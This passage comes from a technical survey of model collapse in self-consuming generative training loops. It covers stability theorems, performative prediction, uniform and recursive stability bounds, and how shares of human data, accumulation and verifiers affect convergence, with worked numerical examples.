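where $r$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood on human data and $s$ the curvature on the model's own output, both counted as positive. The theorem assumes that $r$ is positive, and $s$ can't be negative because it is the average of a square (the Fisher information). So the factor is below 1 for every finite $\lambda$. With many parameters, the same argument applies to each eigenvalue of the Jacobian. In this idealised setting, then, any constant human share makes the loop recover from a small enough error, though it may take a long time. If $s$ is ten times $r$, equal amounts of human and synthetic data give a factor of 0.91 instead of 0.5.

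Bertrand and colleagues left open whether a condition like theirs is necessary. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) later improved their result for mixed data, as a first step towards analysing loops in which people choose among the outputs.

### What finite samples change

With finite data, each round adds a new error while shrinking the old one. Let $e$ be the most by which one round of training misses its target, because of imperfect optimisation and sampling noise, and let $\rho<1$ be the factor by which the loop shrinks deviations. The second theorem by Bertrand and colleagues limits the deviation after $t$ rounds to

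$$\rho^t\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert + e\,(1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots+\rho^t).$$

The sum in brackets stays below $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 2 for $\rho=0.5$ and 10 for $\rho=0.9$. So the loop ends up in a neighbourhood of the fixed point that is larger when the human share is smaller. The sampling part of $e$ shrinks with the square root of the sample size but grows very slowly with the number of rounds, because a longer loop has more chances of drawing an unusually bad sample.

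Under this theorem, a fixed set of human data is enough, without any new data, if it makes up a large enough share of every training set. Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded from their face experiments that a fixed set was not enough. But the theorem assumes that more data bring the trained parameters themselves close to the ideal ones. Bertrand and colleagues call this assumption relatively strong, since such guarantees usually concern the loss.

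If some of the human data are new in each round, one can calculate the error exactly for a table of next-token probabilities. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, consider training sets of $n$ examples, of which a share $h$ is new human data and the rest comes from the latest model. If $R_t$ is the expected squared error in round $t$, then

$$R_t = R_0 + \frac{n-1}{n}(1-h)^2R_{t-1}.$$

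The error is multiplied by $1-h$, as in the Gaussian example, so the squared error is multiplied by $(1-h)^2$. For large $n$, the squared error settles at 1.3 times the first model's with 50% human data, 5.3 times with 10%, and about 50 times with 1%. Without human data, it is $n$ times the first model's.

With a fixed sample size, later models can therefore never be better than the first one. But if the training sets grow without limit and the human share stays above some minimum, the error goes to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that even a share that falls toward zero can be enough. For example, the share could be $1/t$ in round $t$ if the training set has about $t^2$ examples, because the number of new human examples would still grow by about one each round. Round 100 would use 10,000 examples, about 100 of them human.

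### Image generators that keep their photographs

Bertrand and colleagues tested the theory on 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 70,000 low-resolution faces from FFHQ. They used several image generators, including the diffusion model EDM. In each round, the generator produced as many images as there were real photographs. The researchers then added a fraction $\lambda$ of the generated images to the real photographs for the next round of fine-tuning.

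Training on synthetic images alone diverged in every case. Bertrand and colleagues describe EDM as stable compared with those runs, on CIFAR-10 for every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and on FFHQ for $\lambda$ below 0.5. They judge the mixed runs more strictly when discussing them alone, reporting that FID was stable up to $\lambda = 0.1$ but that from 0.2 upwards it rose linearly with the number of rounds for all models and datasets.

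The linear rise in FID is hard to reconcile with the theory. At $\lambda=0.2$, deviations should shrink to about a sixth of their size each round if the model fits well, so FID should level off almost immediately. One possible explanation is that the limited fine-tuning in each round moves the model only part of the way to the optimum that the theorem assumes it reaches. FID might still level off later, but the experiments can't show whether it does.

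The kind of damage also varied between models. As training continued, EDM's precision fell and its recall rose, so its images became less realistic but more varied. DDPM, an older diffusion model, showed the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, so a loop can either increase or reduce variety.

The results were clearer on "two moons", an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in two crescents. Over 50 runs, the distance from the true distribution levelled off when the real points stayed in the training set, including at $\lambda=1$, and diverged when they didn't. The researchers also found that the parameters of EDM and one of the other generators moved further from those of the initial network with purely synthetic training, as expected if the photographs keep the model near its starting point. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows where $\theta^*$ lies for a real network.

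### When the data react to the model

The self-consuming loop is a special case of performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The interest makes them more likely to default, so the model changes the data the bank will use to train its successor.

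Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data distribution that results from deploying model $\theta$. Repeated risk minimisation finds the model with the lowest expected loss on $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, deploys it as $\theta_{t+1}$, and repeats the process on the resulting data. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data distribution it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

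Whether this process converges depends on how strongly the data react. Perdomo and colleagues call the distribution $\epsilon$-sensitive if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \epsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

for every pair of models, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the $\varepsilon$ in the stability theorem.) They also make two assumptions about the loss. Its curvature in the parameters is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, which makes it strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. And it is smooth, which here means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ when the parameters or an example move by one unit. Each round then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the loop is a contraction and converges to a single stable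 model from any starting point.

Retraining may never settle if the data react too strongly to the model. For example, consider a model that predicts a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and has squared loss $(y-\theta)^2$, where the outcome $y$ is 0 if $\theta$ is at least one half and 1 otherwise. If the first model predicts 1, all outcomes are 0, so the next model predicts 0. Then all outcomes are 1. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, because no prediction remains correct once someone uses it. No finite $\epsilon$ describes these data, since a tiny change in $\theta$ around one half changes every outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version, in which a navigation system sends so many drivers to the fastest route that the route is no longer the fastest.

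In the self-consuming loop, the synthetic share determines the sensitivity. If each training set consists of a share $h$ of human data and the rest comes from the latest model,

$$\mathcal{D}(\theta) = h\,P_0 + (1-h)\,p_\theta.$$

Changing the model moves only the synthetic part. Suppose a change of one unit in the parameters moves the model's output by at most $\kappa$. Then $\epsilon = (1-h)\kappa$, and the condition for convergence becomes

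$$h > 1-\frac{\gamma}{\beta\kappa}.$$

For the mean of a Gaussian with width 1, all three constants are 1, so any positive human share is enough. But the condition can be far too strict. One example is a loop that trains the means of two independent Gaussians, with known widths 1 and 10, by maximum likelihood. The loss is a hundred times flatter in the direction of the wide one, so $\gamma/\beta = 0.01$ and the guarantee requires more than 99% human data. Yet each mean still returns at the rate $1-h$, as before. The condition is too strict here because it covers the worst combination of flat and steep directions, which never occurs in this loop.

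The guarantee is even weaker with finite samples. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining gets within $\delta$ of the stable point if the number of examples per round grows like $1/(\epsilon\delta)^m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions of the data. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 dimensions, so with $\epsilon\delta=0.1$ this formula gives a number with more than 3,000 digits. The theorem therefore shows how retraining can work but is no practical guide to how many photographs to collect.

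### Stable models that perform badly

A stable model is the best response to the data it causes, but that data can still be very bad. Perdomo and colleagues separately define a performatively optimal model as the one with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would cause. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easier to check because it only requires training on one distribution, while checking optimality requires comparing every possible model in this way.

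Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react weakly enough. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model is the worst one. Suppose that using model $\theta$ moves every data point to $z=0.75\,\theta$, and that the loss is $\theta^2/2 - \theta z$. For given data, the best model is $\theta=z$, so each round multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75. Starting from 8, the models are 6, 4.5, 3.4 and so on towards 0. The loss of a model on the data that it causes is

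$$\frac{\theta^2}{2}-0.75\,\theta^2 = -\frac{\theta^2}{4},$$

so it rises from −16 to −9, then to −5.1, and finally to 0, the highest value possible. Every retraining step is the right response to the latest data, and every step makes the result worse. In general this happens when $\epsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, where retraining is guaranteed to converge. Allowing a wider range of $\theta$ makes the gap between the stable and the optimal model as large as one likes.

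This objection doesn't carry over directly to generative models, because their developers care about the loss on human data. Let a model learn only the variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian whose true variance is 1. Retraining gives a new variance of $h+(1-h)\sigma^2$, so the stable value is 1, which is correct. The performatively optimal value minimises

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2 + \frac{h+(1-h)\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

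and the answer is $\sigma^2 = h$. With 10% human data, the "optimal" model would have lost 90% of its variance, because a narrow distribution makes its own output easy to predict. Here one should prefer the stable model.

The stable model can still be a poor copy of human data if the learner has a persistent flaw. One example is a single Gaussian fitted to two separate clusters. With unlimited samples and some human data in every round, the training loop returns to this model after every disturbance just as fast as it would to a perfect one.

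Biased sampling moves the fixed point. The proof that $\theta^*$ is a fixed point requires the synthetic data to come from the model's own distribution, and sampling at a low temperature violates this. In the earlier 70/30 choice, with 5% human data in each round and a sampling temperature of 0.5, the loop has two stable fixed points. The option that people prefer makes up nearly all of the model's output at one point and only about 0.1% at the other. The loop settles at the first if that option's share of the training data starts above about 49%, and at the second if it starts below. Once it has settled at either point, the loop returns there after a small correction.

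### Retraining on stored datasets

Repeated risk minimisation uses only the data caused by the latest model, but developers often still have the earlier datasets. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) study retraining on weighted combinations of them. These methods have the same stable points as ordinary retraining. In a related setting, ordinary retraining is guaranteed to converge if a measure of feedback strength is below 1. They show that training on the average of the last two datasets extends this guarantee to values up to $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.155. They also prove that, under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, no weighting of old datasets can reduce the factor per round to less than half of $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ for some problems.

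Khorsandi and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change their data in response to a credit model, and measured how much each model's loss shifted after the applicants responded. Using the last two datasets instead of one nearly halved this shift in the early rounds. Using all of them reduced it further, though each additional dataset reduced it by less.

A calculation with one parameter shows when averaging helps. Suppose the model overshoots, and each round turns a deviation of 1 into −1.1. Under ordinary retraining, the deviation changes sign and grows by 10% each round. Training on the average of the last two datasets cancels much of this swing, and deviations shrink by about 26% per round. But if each round turns a deviation of 1 into +1.1, there is no swing to cancel, and the deviation still grows by about 7% per round with averaging. The wider threshold may therefore not apply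 to loops in which errors keep their direction.

The self-consuming loop is one of these, since its factor in the Gaussian example is $1-h$, which is positive. With 10% human data in every dataset, averaging the last two would lengthen an error's half-life from 6.6 rounds to 9.9. Keeping old data reduces sampling noise, as the regression under accumulation showed, but it also slows recovery from errors already in the data.

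### What neural networks do not satisfy

Strong convexity rules out nearly all neural networks. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes a network's parameters but not the function it computes. A good solution therefore has many equivalents with different parameters, while a strongly convex loss has only one lowest point. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a smooth loss that is convex but has no curvature, in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data react to the model.

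Bertrand and colleagues require curvature only near $\theta^*$, but many networks don't meet even this condition. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change any output. The likelihood is therefore flat in that direction, and $\alpha$ is 0. This probably matters more for the theorem than for the retraining loop, because drift in such a direction doesn't change the model's output.

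One way to avoid the problem is to measure curvature in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Khorsandi and colleagues do this for their result on two datasets, following earlier work by Mofakhami and colleagues. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction whatever network produces it. This approach requires that the learner be able to represent the average of any two of its models and that each round find the exact minimum of the loss. A very large network may nearly meet the first requirement, but ordinary training does not guarantee the second.

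The need to start near the optimum is harder to remove. The stability theorem guarantees that some safe distance $\delta$ exists, but Bertrand and colleagues give no formula for it, so a developer cannot check whether the first model is close enough. The theorem also assumes that each round of training moves to the nearest local optimum, so it describes fine-tuning. A developer who trains every generation from scratch may land near a different optimum each time, and the theorem then gives no guarantee, even with a large share of human data.

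## Sensitivity to single examples, and why consistency is not enough

A loop that returns to its fixed point corrects errors in the model. Errors can also enter through the data, and one odd example may do great damage if the learning algorithm is very sensitive to it. Learning theorists measure this sensitivity by changing a single training example and comparing the models trained with and without the change.

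### Uniform stability

Let $S$ be a training set of $n$ examples and $S'$ the same set with one example replaced. Write $A(S)$ for the model that algorithm $A$ produces from $S$, and $\ell(A(S),z)$ for its loss on an example $z$. In 2002, Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff called an algorithm uniformly stable with parameter $\beta_n$ if

$$|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)| \le \beta_n$$

for every $S$, every $S'$ and every $z$. For example, take a learner that predicts the average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. Replacing one number moves the average by at most $1/n$ and changes the loss by at most $2/n$, so $\beta_n = 2/n$.

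A small $\beta_n$ limits the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's expected loss on new examples and its average loss on its training set. To see why, draw a new example $z'$ and put it into the training set in place of an old one to get $S'$. Now $z'$ is a training example for $A(S')$, so on average $A(S')$ has the same loss on $z'$ as $A(S)$ has on its own training examples. The expected gap is therefore

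$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z')-\ell(A(S'),z')\big].$$

Both losses are measured on the same example, and the two training sets differ in one place, so the gap is at most $\beta_n$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same identity to show that average stability equals the expected generalisation error. In the averaging example, the true gap is $2\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the numbers. This variance is at most 1/4, so the gap is at most $0.5/n$, a quarter of the bound.

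This argument does not depend on the number of parameters, which makes it attractive for large networks. According to Fu and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, has a $\beta_n$ of order $(\log n)/n$ if the loss is smooth and cannot change too fast. Some methods that penalise complicated solutions achieve a rate of $1/n$.

A bound on the average gap doesn't guarantee a small gap for the one training set that a developer has, as *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) points out. The classic bound for a single training set, which *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) restates for losses between 0 and 1, limits the gap to

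$$\sqrt{\frac{1+12n\beta_n}{2n\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 examples, $\beta_n=1/n$ and $\delta=5\%$, this is 0.11. With $\beta_n=1/\sqrt n$ it is 1.1, which is no limit at all for a loss that never exceeds 1. Later work has improved on this formula, but the rate at which $\beta_n$ falls remains important.

Language models fit this definition badly because they use log loss. Suppose "piano" follows "She opened the" in only one of $n$ sentences. Maximum likelihood gives it a probability of $1/n$, and replacing that sentence lowers the probability to zero, which makes the loss on "piano" infinite. Adding one imaginary sentence for each of the three continuations keeps the loss finite, but the replacement still halves the probability, from $2/(n+3)$ to $1/(n+3)$, which raises the loss by 0.69 nats however large $n$ is. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*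 (2026) calls uniform stability the most restrictive of the common definitions. Versions that average over likely datasets and examples give such rare words little weight, and with the imaginary sentences added, the average change in loss shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

### One human example, many generations later

Uniform stability covers one round of training. Fu and colleagues extend the idea to the whole loop. Let $S_0$ and $S_0'$ be two human datasets that differ in one example, and run the loop from each. A generative model $G$ is recursively stable with parameter $\gamma$ at generation $i$ if

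$$d\big(G^{(i)}(S_0),\,G^{(i)}(S_0')\big)\le\gamma$$

for every such pair, where $G^{(i)}$ is its output at generation $i$ and $d$ is some measure of distance, such as total variation.

Recursive stability by itself does not keep a model close to human data. In the Gaussian loop under the replace regime, with known width 1 and 100 examples per round, moving one human example by one standard deviation shifts the first mean by 0.01, and this shift carries over to every later mean. The total variation distance between the synthetic datasets generated with and without this change is 0.04 in the first generation but 0.004 in the hundredth, because sampling noise has built up. By then, the same noise has moved the mean one standard deviation from the truth, on average, so the loop becomes more stable by this measure while it drifts away from the human data.

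### The error bound, term by term

For this reason, the main theorem by Fu and colleagues combines recursive stability with a separate limit on drift. They consider a learner that trains on the mixed dataset of generation $i$, of which a share $h$ comes from the original human data and the rest from the latest generative model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between its expected loss on human data and its training loss is at most a constant times

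$$\begin{aligned}&\gamma hM\log(nh)\log\tfrac1\delta \;+\; M\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\\ &+\beta_n\Big(\log n\,\log\tfrac1\delta+h\sqrt{(1-h)\,n\log\tfrac1\delta}\Big) \;+\; M\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\frac{1-(1-h)^i}{h}.\end{aligned}$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between each generative model's training data and its output.

- The first term is the effect of one human example on the synthetic data. It vanishes with more data if $\gamma$ falls faster than $1/\log n$, which is a mild requirement.
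- The second is ordinary sampling noise, and is the same as it would be without a loop.
- The third depends on the learner's own uniform stability. Because of the factor $\sqrt n$, $\beta_n$ has to fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Stochastic gradient descent meets this condition under the assumptions above.
- The fourth is the drift away from human data over the generations.

The drift term comes from a recursion much like the one behind the feedback stability theorem. Let $e_i$ be the difference between the expected loss on human data and on the mixture of generation $i$. Only the synthetic share can cause a difference. It inherits $e_{i-1}$ from the previous mixture, and imperfect copying adds up to $2Md_{\mathrm{TV}}$, so

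$$e_i \le (1-h)\,(e_{i-1}+2M\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}).$$

Adding up the rounds gives at most $2Md_{\mathrm{TV}}$ times the drift factor $(1-(1-h)^i)/h$:

| Human share | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 50 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | just under 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 63.4 | 100 |
| Approaching 0% | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | none |

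As the number of generations grows, the factor approaches $1/h$, where $h$ is the human share, the same limit as for a recurring bias. With 10% human data, it therefore stays below 10. As the human share approaches zero, the factor approaches the number of generations, so in a loop of only ten generations, 1% human data is hardly better than none.

More data can reduce $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, but slowly. Fu and colleagues cite a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for both diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (the family that includes StyleGAN2), so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples.

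These results limit only the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data, so a learner with a high training loss can satisfy the bound and still be useless.

### Transformers that learn from the prompt

Fu and colleagues then prove recursive stability for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but only for in-context learning. In this setting, the prompt contains $n$ solved examples and one new question, and the transformer answers by following the pattern, without any change to its weights. In their loop, the transformer's answers become examples in the next prompt, mixed with the original ones. This resembles a chat in which the model's earlier answers stay in the prompt more than it resembles training a new model.

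They find that after $i$ generations, changing one human example changes the output by at most a constant times

$$(1-h)^i\,\frac{B^{(i+1)L}}{2n+1}, \qquad B=(1+2B_W)\,e^{2B_W},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $B_W$ limits the size of the attention weights. The factor $B^{iL}$ grows exponentially with the generations, and $(1-h)^i$ has to cancel it. In a long loop, this requires a human share of at least $1-B^{-L}$.

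Fu and colleagues correctly describe this as a constant share, but the constant is close to 1 for most realistic values. With $B_W=0.1$, six layers require 90% human data, and 32 layers allow about one synthetic example in 200,000. With $B_W=1$, six layers allow about one in 119 million. Fu and colleagues argue that depth is typically small in practice, citing a six-layer model from an earlier experiment, but large language models have many more layers. A real transformer may be far more stable than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

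They also analyse accumulation in the same in-context setting, where the drift term grows only with the logarithm of the total amount of data, much as a recurring bias did under accumulation. But the term for sensitivity to single examples contains $i!$, which is about 3.6 million at generation 10, so the bound is informative only for short loops or enormous prompts.

### What a text detector implies

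Suppose a program can tell human from model-written documents and is right 97% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of both. Consider the event that it labels a document as model-written. The probability of this event is higher for model text than for human text by

$$2\times0.97-1=0.94.$$

The total variation distance between the two kinds of text is therefore at least 0.94.

In the first generation, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ in the bound is this distance between human text and the model's text. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, two expected losses cannot differ by more than $M$, and a distance of 0.94 lowers that limit only to $0.94M$. The drift term therefore barely improves on the trivial limit after one round, whatever the human share. To keep the term below $0.1M$ in the long run with 10% human data, the distance would have to be at most 0.01. At that distance, no detector could be right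 more than 50.5% of the time.

Fu and colleagues don't make this calculation, so the conclusion is an inference from their bound. It also doesn't mean that text models drift badly. Total variation compares whole documents, and many tiny differences add up over a long text. The distance between one toss of a fair coin and one toss of a coin with a 55% chance of heads is 0.05. For 1,000 tosses it is about 0.89, although the distance for each toss is still 0.05. A model could predict the next word nearly as well as possible and still write pages that a detector recognises. A useful bound for text would have to use smaller units, such as the error in each next-token distribution.

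The distance also depends on the model and its sampling temperature. Text from a tuned chatbot at a low temperature should be much easier to recognise than text from a base model sampled at temperature 1. Where detection is easy enough to make the bound vacuous, developers can filter out the synthetic text instead.

### Consistent learners that collapse

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the truth as its sample of real data grows. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that some consistent learners are safe as long as the original data stay in the training set, but others are not.

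In their loop, maximum likelihood starts from $n$ human examples. Each round adds $n$ examples from the latest model to everything collected so far, so the human share after $T$ rounds of training is $1/T$. They assume that the log-probabilities are smooth in the parameters and that every model in the family gives positive probability to the same set of outcomes. The data must also carry some information about every parameter near the truth. Then, if $n$ is at least a constant times

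$$(\log T+1)^2\,\log^2\!\Big(\frac{7dT}{\delta}\Big),$$

the model's parameters are within a constant times $\sqrt{\log(4d/\delta)/n}$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The number of rounds does not appear in this error. It only affects how large $n$ has to be, and even there the effect is small. For one parameter and $\delta=5\%$, going from ten rounds to a million multiplies the required sample by about 135.

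The proof generalises the regression example. When the parameters are near their true values, each round moves them by a random error divided by the number of batches so far, so the variances again add up to at most $\pi^2/6$ times that of the first round. This bound requires the errors to average to zero, and sampling at a low temperature would prevent that.

Barzilai and Shamir then construct a consistent learner that collapses in the second round. Its models have two parameters, $a$ between 0 and 1/4 and $\mu$ between 2 and 3, and the distribution

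$$\tfrac12U[0,1]+\tfrac{1-a}{2}\,U[0,1-2a]+\tfrac a4\,U[2,3]+\tfrac a4\,U[\mu,\mu+f(a)],$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution on an interval. The width $f(a)$ shrinks extremely fast as $a$ grows, so the last part is a tall, narrow spike. The human data have $a=0$ and are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In the first round, the likelihood is highest when the second interval ends at the largest human example. That example is typically about $1/n$ below 1, so $a$ is about $1/(2n)$. With 1,000 examples, the model's total variation distance from the true distribution is at most 0.007 in 99.9% of cases. But the model places probability $a/2$ between 2 and 3, where human examples never fall. For large $n$, the chance that at least one of its $n$ synthetic examples falls there is about 20%.

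If one does, the second model can give that example an enormous likelihood by placing the spike on it. A larger $a$ makes the spike narrower and higher, and the gain in likelihood outweighs the poorer fit to the other data, so $a$ jumps. At $a=1/4$, the distance from the truth is 0.25, even though half of the training set is still human data.

A single example has changed the whole model. Uniform stability rules this out, but consistency allows it because people never produce an example between 2 and 3. Given enough data, the learner can also learn a distribution with a small positive $a$. But the first model has an $a$ of about $1/(2n)$, and $n$ examples are not enough to learn that distribution.

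This family depends on $n$, which is somewhat artificial. A second construction uses a single family for every sample size. Its models move a little probability from the interval between 0 and 1 into the next interval and, once an example has landed there, into the one after that. Eventually an example lands far enough out for a spike to take over. The number of rounds until the total variation distance reaches 3/8 can grow arbitrarily slowly with $n$, for instance like $\log\log n$, which rises only from 2.6 to 3.3 as $n$ goes from a million to a trillion.

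Barzilai and Shamir think the difference is due to smoothness, since in both constructions a tiny change in the parameters can change the distribution enormously. They expect neural networks to satisfy their assumptions at least approximately, because the output layer gives every token a positive probability and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) keeps the function smooth. Their requirement that the data carry information about every parameter is harder to meet, for the same reason that the curvature condition in the stability theorem is.

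Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, replace smoothness with a stronger form of consistency. They assume that with $n$ real examples, the learner's error is at most a constant times $n^{-p}$ for every distribution in a class that also contains all mixtures of its members. With enough data, such a learner cannot fail on its own first model. If all data are kept and a constant share $h$ of each new batch is human, the error falls at least as fast as $t^{-\min(p,h)}$ over $t$ rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor when $p=h$. With $p=1/4$, halving the guaranteed error bound takes 16 times as many rounds if 50% of the new data is human, and 1,024 times as many if 10% is. If the human examples are a biased sample, the loop converges to the biased distribution.

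### When model labels outvote human ones

Many learners choose the model with the lowest average loss on all their data, a method called empirical risk minimisation. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if such a learner can't tell human and synthetic examples apart. The learner keeps all earlier data, and a constant share $h$ of each new batch is human.

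For estimating a mean, the method converges to the truth for any positive human share, but the speed depends heavily on $h$. With more than 50% human data, the squared error falls as $1/t$, as it would without synthetic data. Below 50% it falls as $t^{-2h}$. (At exactly 50% there is an extra factor of $\log t$. Amin and colleagues leave it out of their simplified bound, but it follows from their exact formula.) Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, find the same rates and calculate how much more data it takes to halve the squared error:

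| Human share of new data | Growth in total data needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | about $10^{15}$ times |

With no new human data, weighting all examples equally is worse than ignoring the synthetic ones, because accumulation again raises the squared error by up to 64.5%. When 5 to 10% of the new data are human and the pool holds a million examples, Turgeman and Tirer calculate that averaging the human and synthetic examples together is only as accurate as averaging about a thousandth of the human examples alone.

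Classification can fail permanently. In the example by Amin and colleagues, inputs are −1, 0 or 1, and the correct answer is "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. The input 0 occurs with probability $1/n$. With $n=100$, the chance that it is missing from the first 100 human examples is 37%, the same as for "piano". If it is missing, the learner has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, later rounds mix correct labels for 0 from people with wrong ones from the model, and the next model adopts the majority label.

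The wrong label's lead is a random walk that goes up by one with probability $1-h$ and down by one with probability $h$. If $h$ is at least one half, the correct label eventually catches up. If $h$ is smaller, it never catches up with probability $1-2h$, which is 80% with 10% human data. If the first guess is wrong half the time, about 15% of all runs get this input wrong forever, even though they collect an unlimited number of correct human labels for it. The loss is only 1% because this input is rare.

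The mean recovers because every human example affects an average, while a minority of examples cannot change a majority vote. A learner that gave each label as often as it occurred in the data would recover here too, because each new batch would contain a smaller share of wrong labels than the data before it. For next-token probabilities, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that such a loop converges to the human distribution for any constant human share, if the samples are large enough for noise to be negligible.

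Amin and colleagues give two algorithms that learn the correct rule for any positive human share. The first occasionally releases a classifier that answers at random, and trains only on the labels from those rounds. With 10% human data, 55% of these labels are correct, since people supply 10% and random guessing gets half of the other 90% right. The correct label is therefore always in the majority. However, the error falls only as $t^{-1/4}$, and users sometimes receive a useless classifier.

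The second algorithm relies on the learner still having its previous model. A label that contradicts that model must have come from a person, while a label that agrees with it could have come from a person or the model. The learner therefore treats the contradictions as known errors of the old model and all other inputs as unknown. From these it works out where the old model is wrong and reverses its answers there. The error falls as $t^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors.

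The proof ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that the human share is known and that people never make mistakes. The idea would be difficult to apply to text because a language model gives almost every sentence some positive probability, so very few sentences could only have come from a person.

### How fast the human share may fall

Barzilai and Shamir's theorem allows the share of human data to vanish, whereas *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing it eventually fails. The results are compatible because they depend on how the amount of data grows and on what counts as failure.

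The Gaussian mean with known width 1 shows the effect of sample size. Suppose each training set contains a share $1/t$ of new human data in round $t$, and the rest comes only from the latest model. If the set has $N_t$ examples, the squared error $V_t$ follows

$$V_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)^2V_t+\frac1{N_t}.$$

The same declining share leads to three very different outcomes:

| Training set in round $t$ | New human examples | Squared error in the long run |
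|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100/t$ | grows as $t/300$ |
| $100t$ | 100 | settles at 0.005 |
| $100t^2$ | $100t$ | falls as $1/(100t)$ |

With a training set of constant size, a declining share of human data means fewer human examples each round, and sampling noise dominates. If the training set grows in proportion to $t$, the number of human examples per round stays constant, and so does the error. Barzilai and Shamir's loop adds no human data after the start but keeps all the old data, so its training set also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

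Their theorem guarantees only that the error stays near that of the first model over many rounds, not that it goes to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty likewise show that accumulation alone cannot improve a model from round to round. Turgeman and Tirer point out that, for a fixed $n$, Barzilai and Shamir's guarantee also covers only a finite number of rounds.

Turgeman and Tirer find the exact condition for the error of a fitted Gaussian to go to zero when human and synthetic data accumulate together. Let $h_t$ be the human share of the batch added in round $t$, $n_t$ the size of the batch, and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the whole pool afterwards. The mean and the covariance both converge to the truth if and only if

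$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty h_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty.$$

Each term is the new human data as a fraction of the whole pool. Hardt proves the same condition for next-token probabilities without sampling noise. If batches are equal in size, each new batch makes up roughly $1/t$ of the pool, so a human share of $1/t$ in each batch adds about $1/t^2$ per round, and the sum stays finite. The sum is also finite for a share of $1/\sqrt t$. A share of $1/\log(t+2)$ falls slowly enough for the sum to diverge, but it would still be 14% after 1,000 rounds.

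Failing to meet the condition does little harm, because accumulation keeps the error bounded. Turgeman and Tirer show that, for batches of any size, the expected squared error of the mean is at most twice that of the first model. In their experiment with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, FID never improved without new photographs but stayed bounded. With any constant share of new photographs, FID was better than its starting value in every round, although at low shares it eventually stopped improving.

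## Selecting model output with verifiers and human choices

A developer with little new human data can still influence the loop by discarding some of the model's output before the next round. A verifier is any test, program, person or model that decides which outputs stay. Suppose output $x$ passes with probability $k(x)$, and the next model learns only from what passes and reproduces its proportions. Then

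$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{k(x)\,p_t(x)}{\sum_{x'}k(x')\,p_t(x')}.$$

Each round multiplies an output's probability by its chance of passing, and the denominator makes the results add up to one.

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, 54 correct and 8 wrong answers remain out of 100. The next model is then right 87% of the time, and another round raises this to 97%. A verifier that instead passes 60% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones leaves 36 of each, so accuracy falls to 50%, and to 40% after another round.

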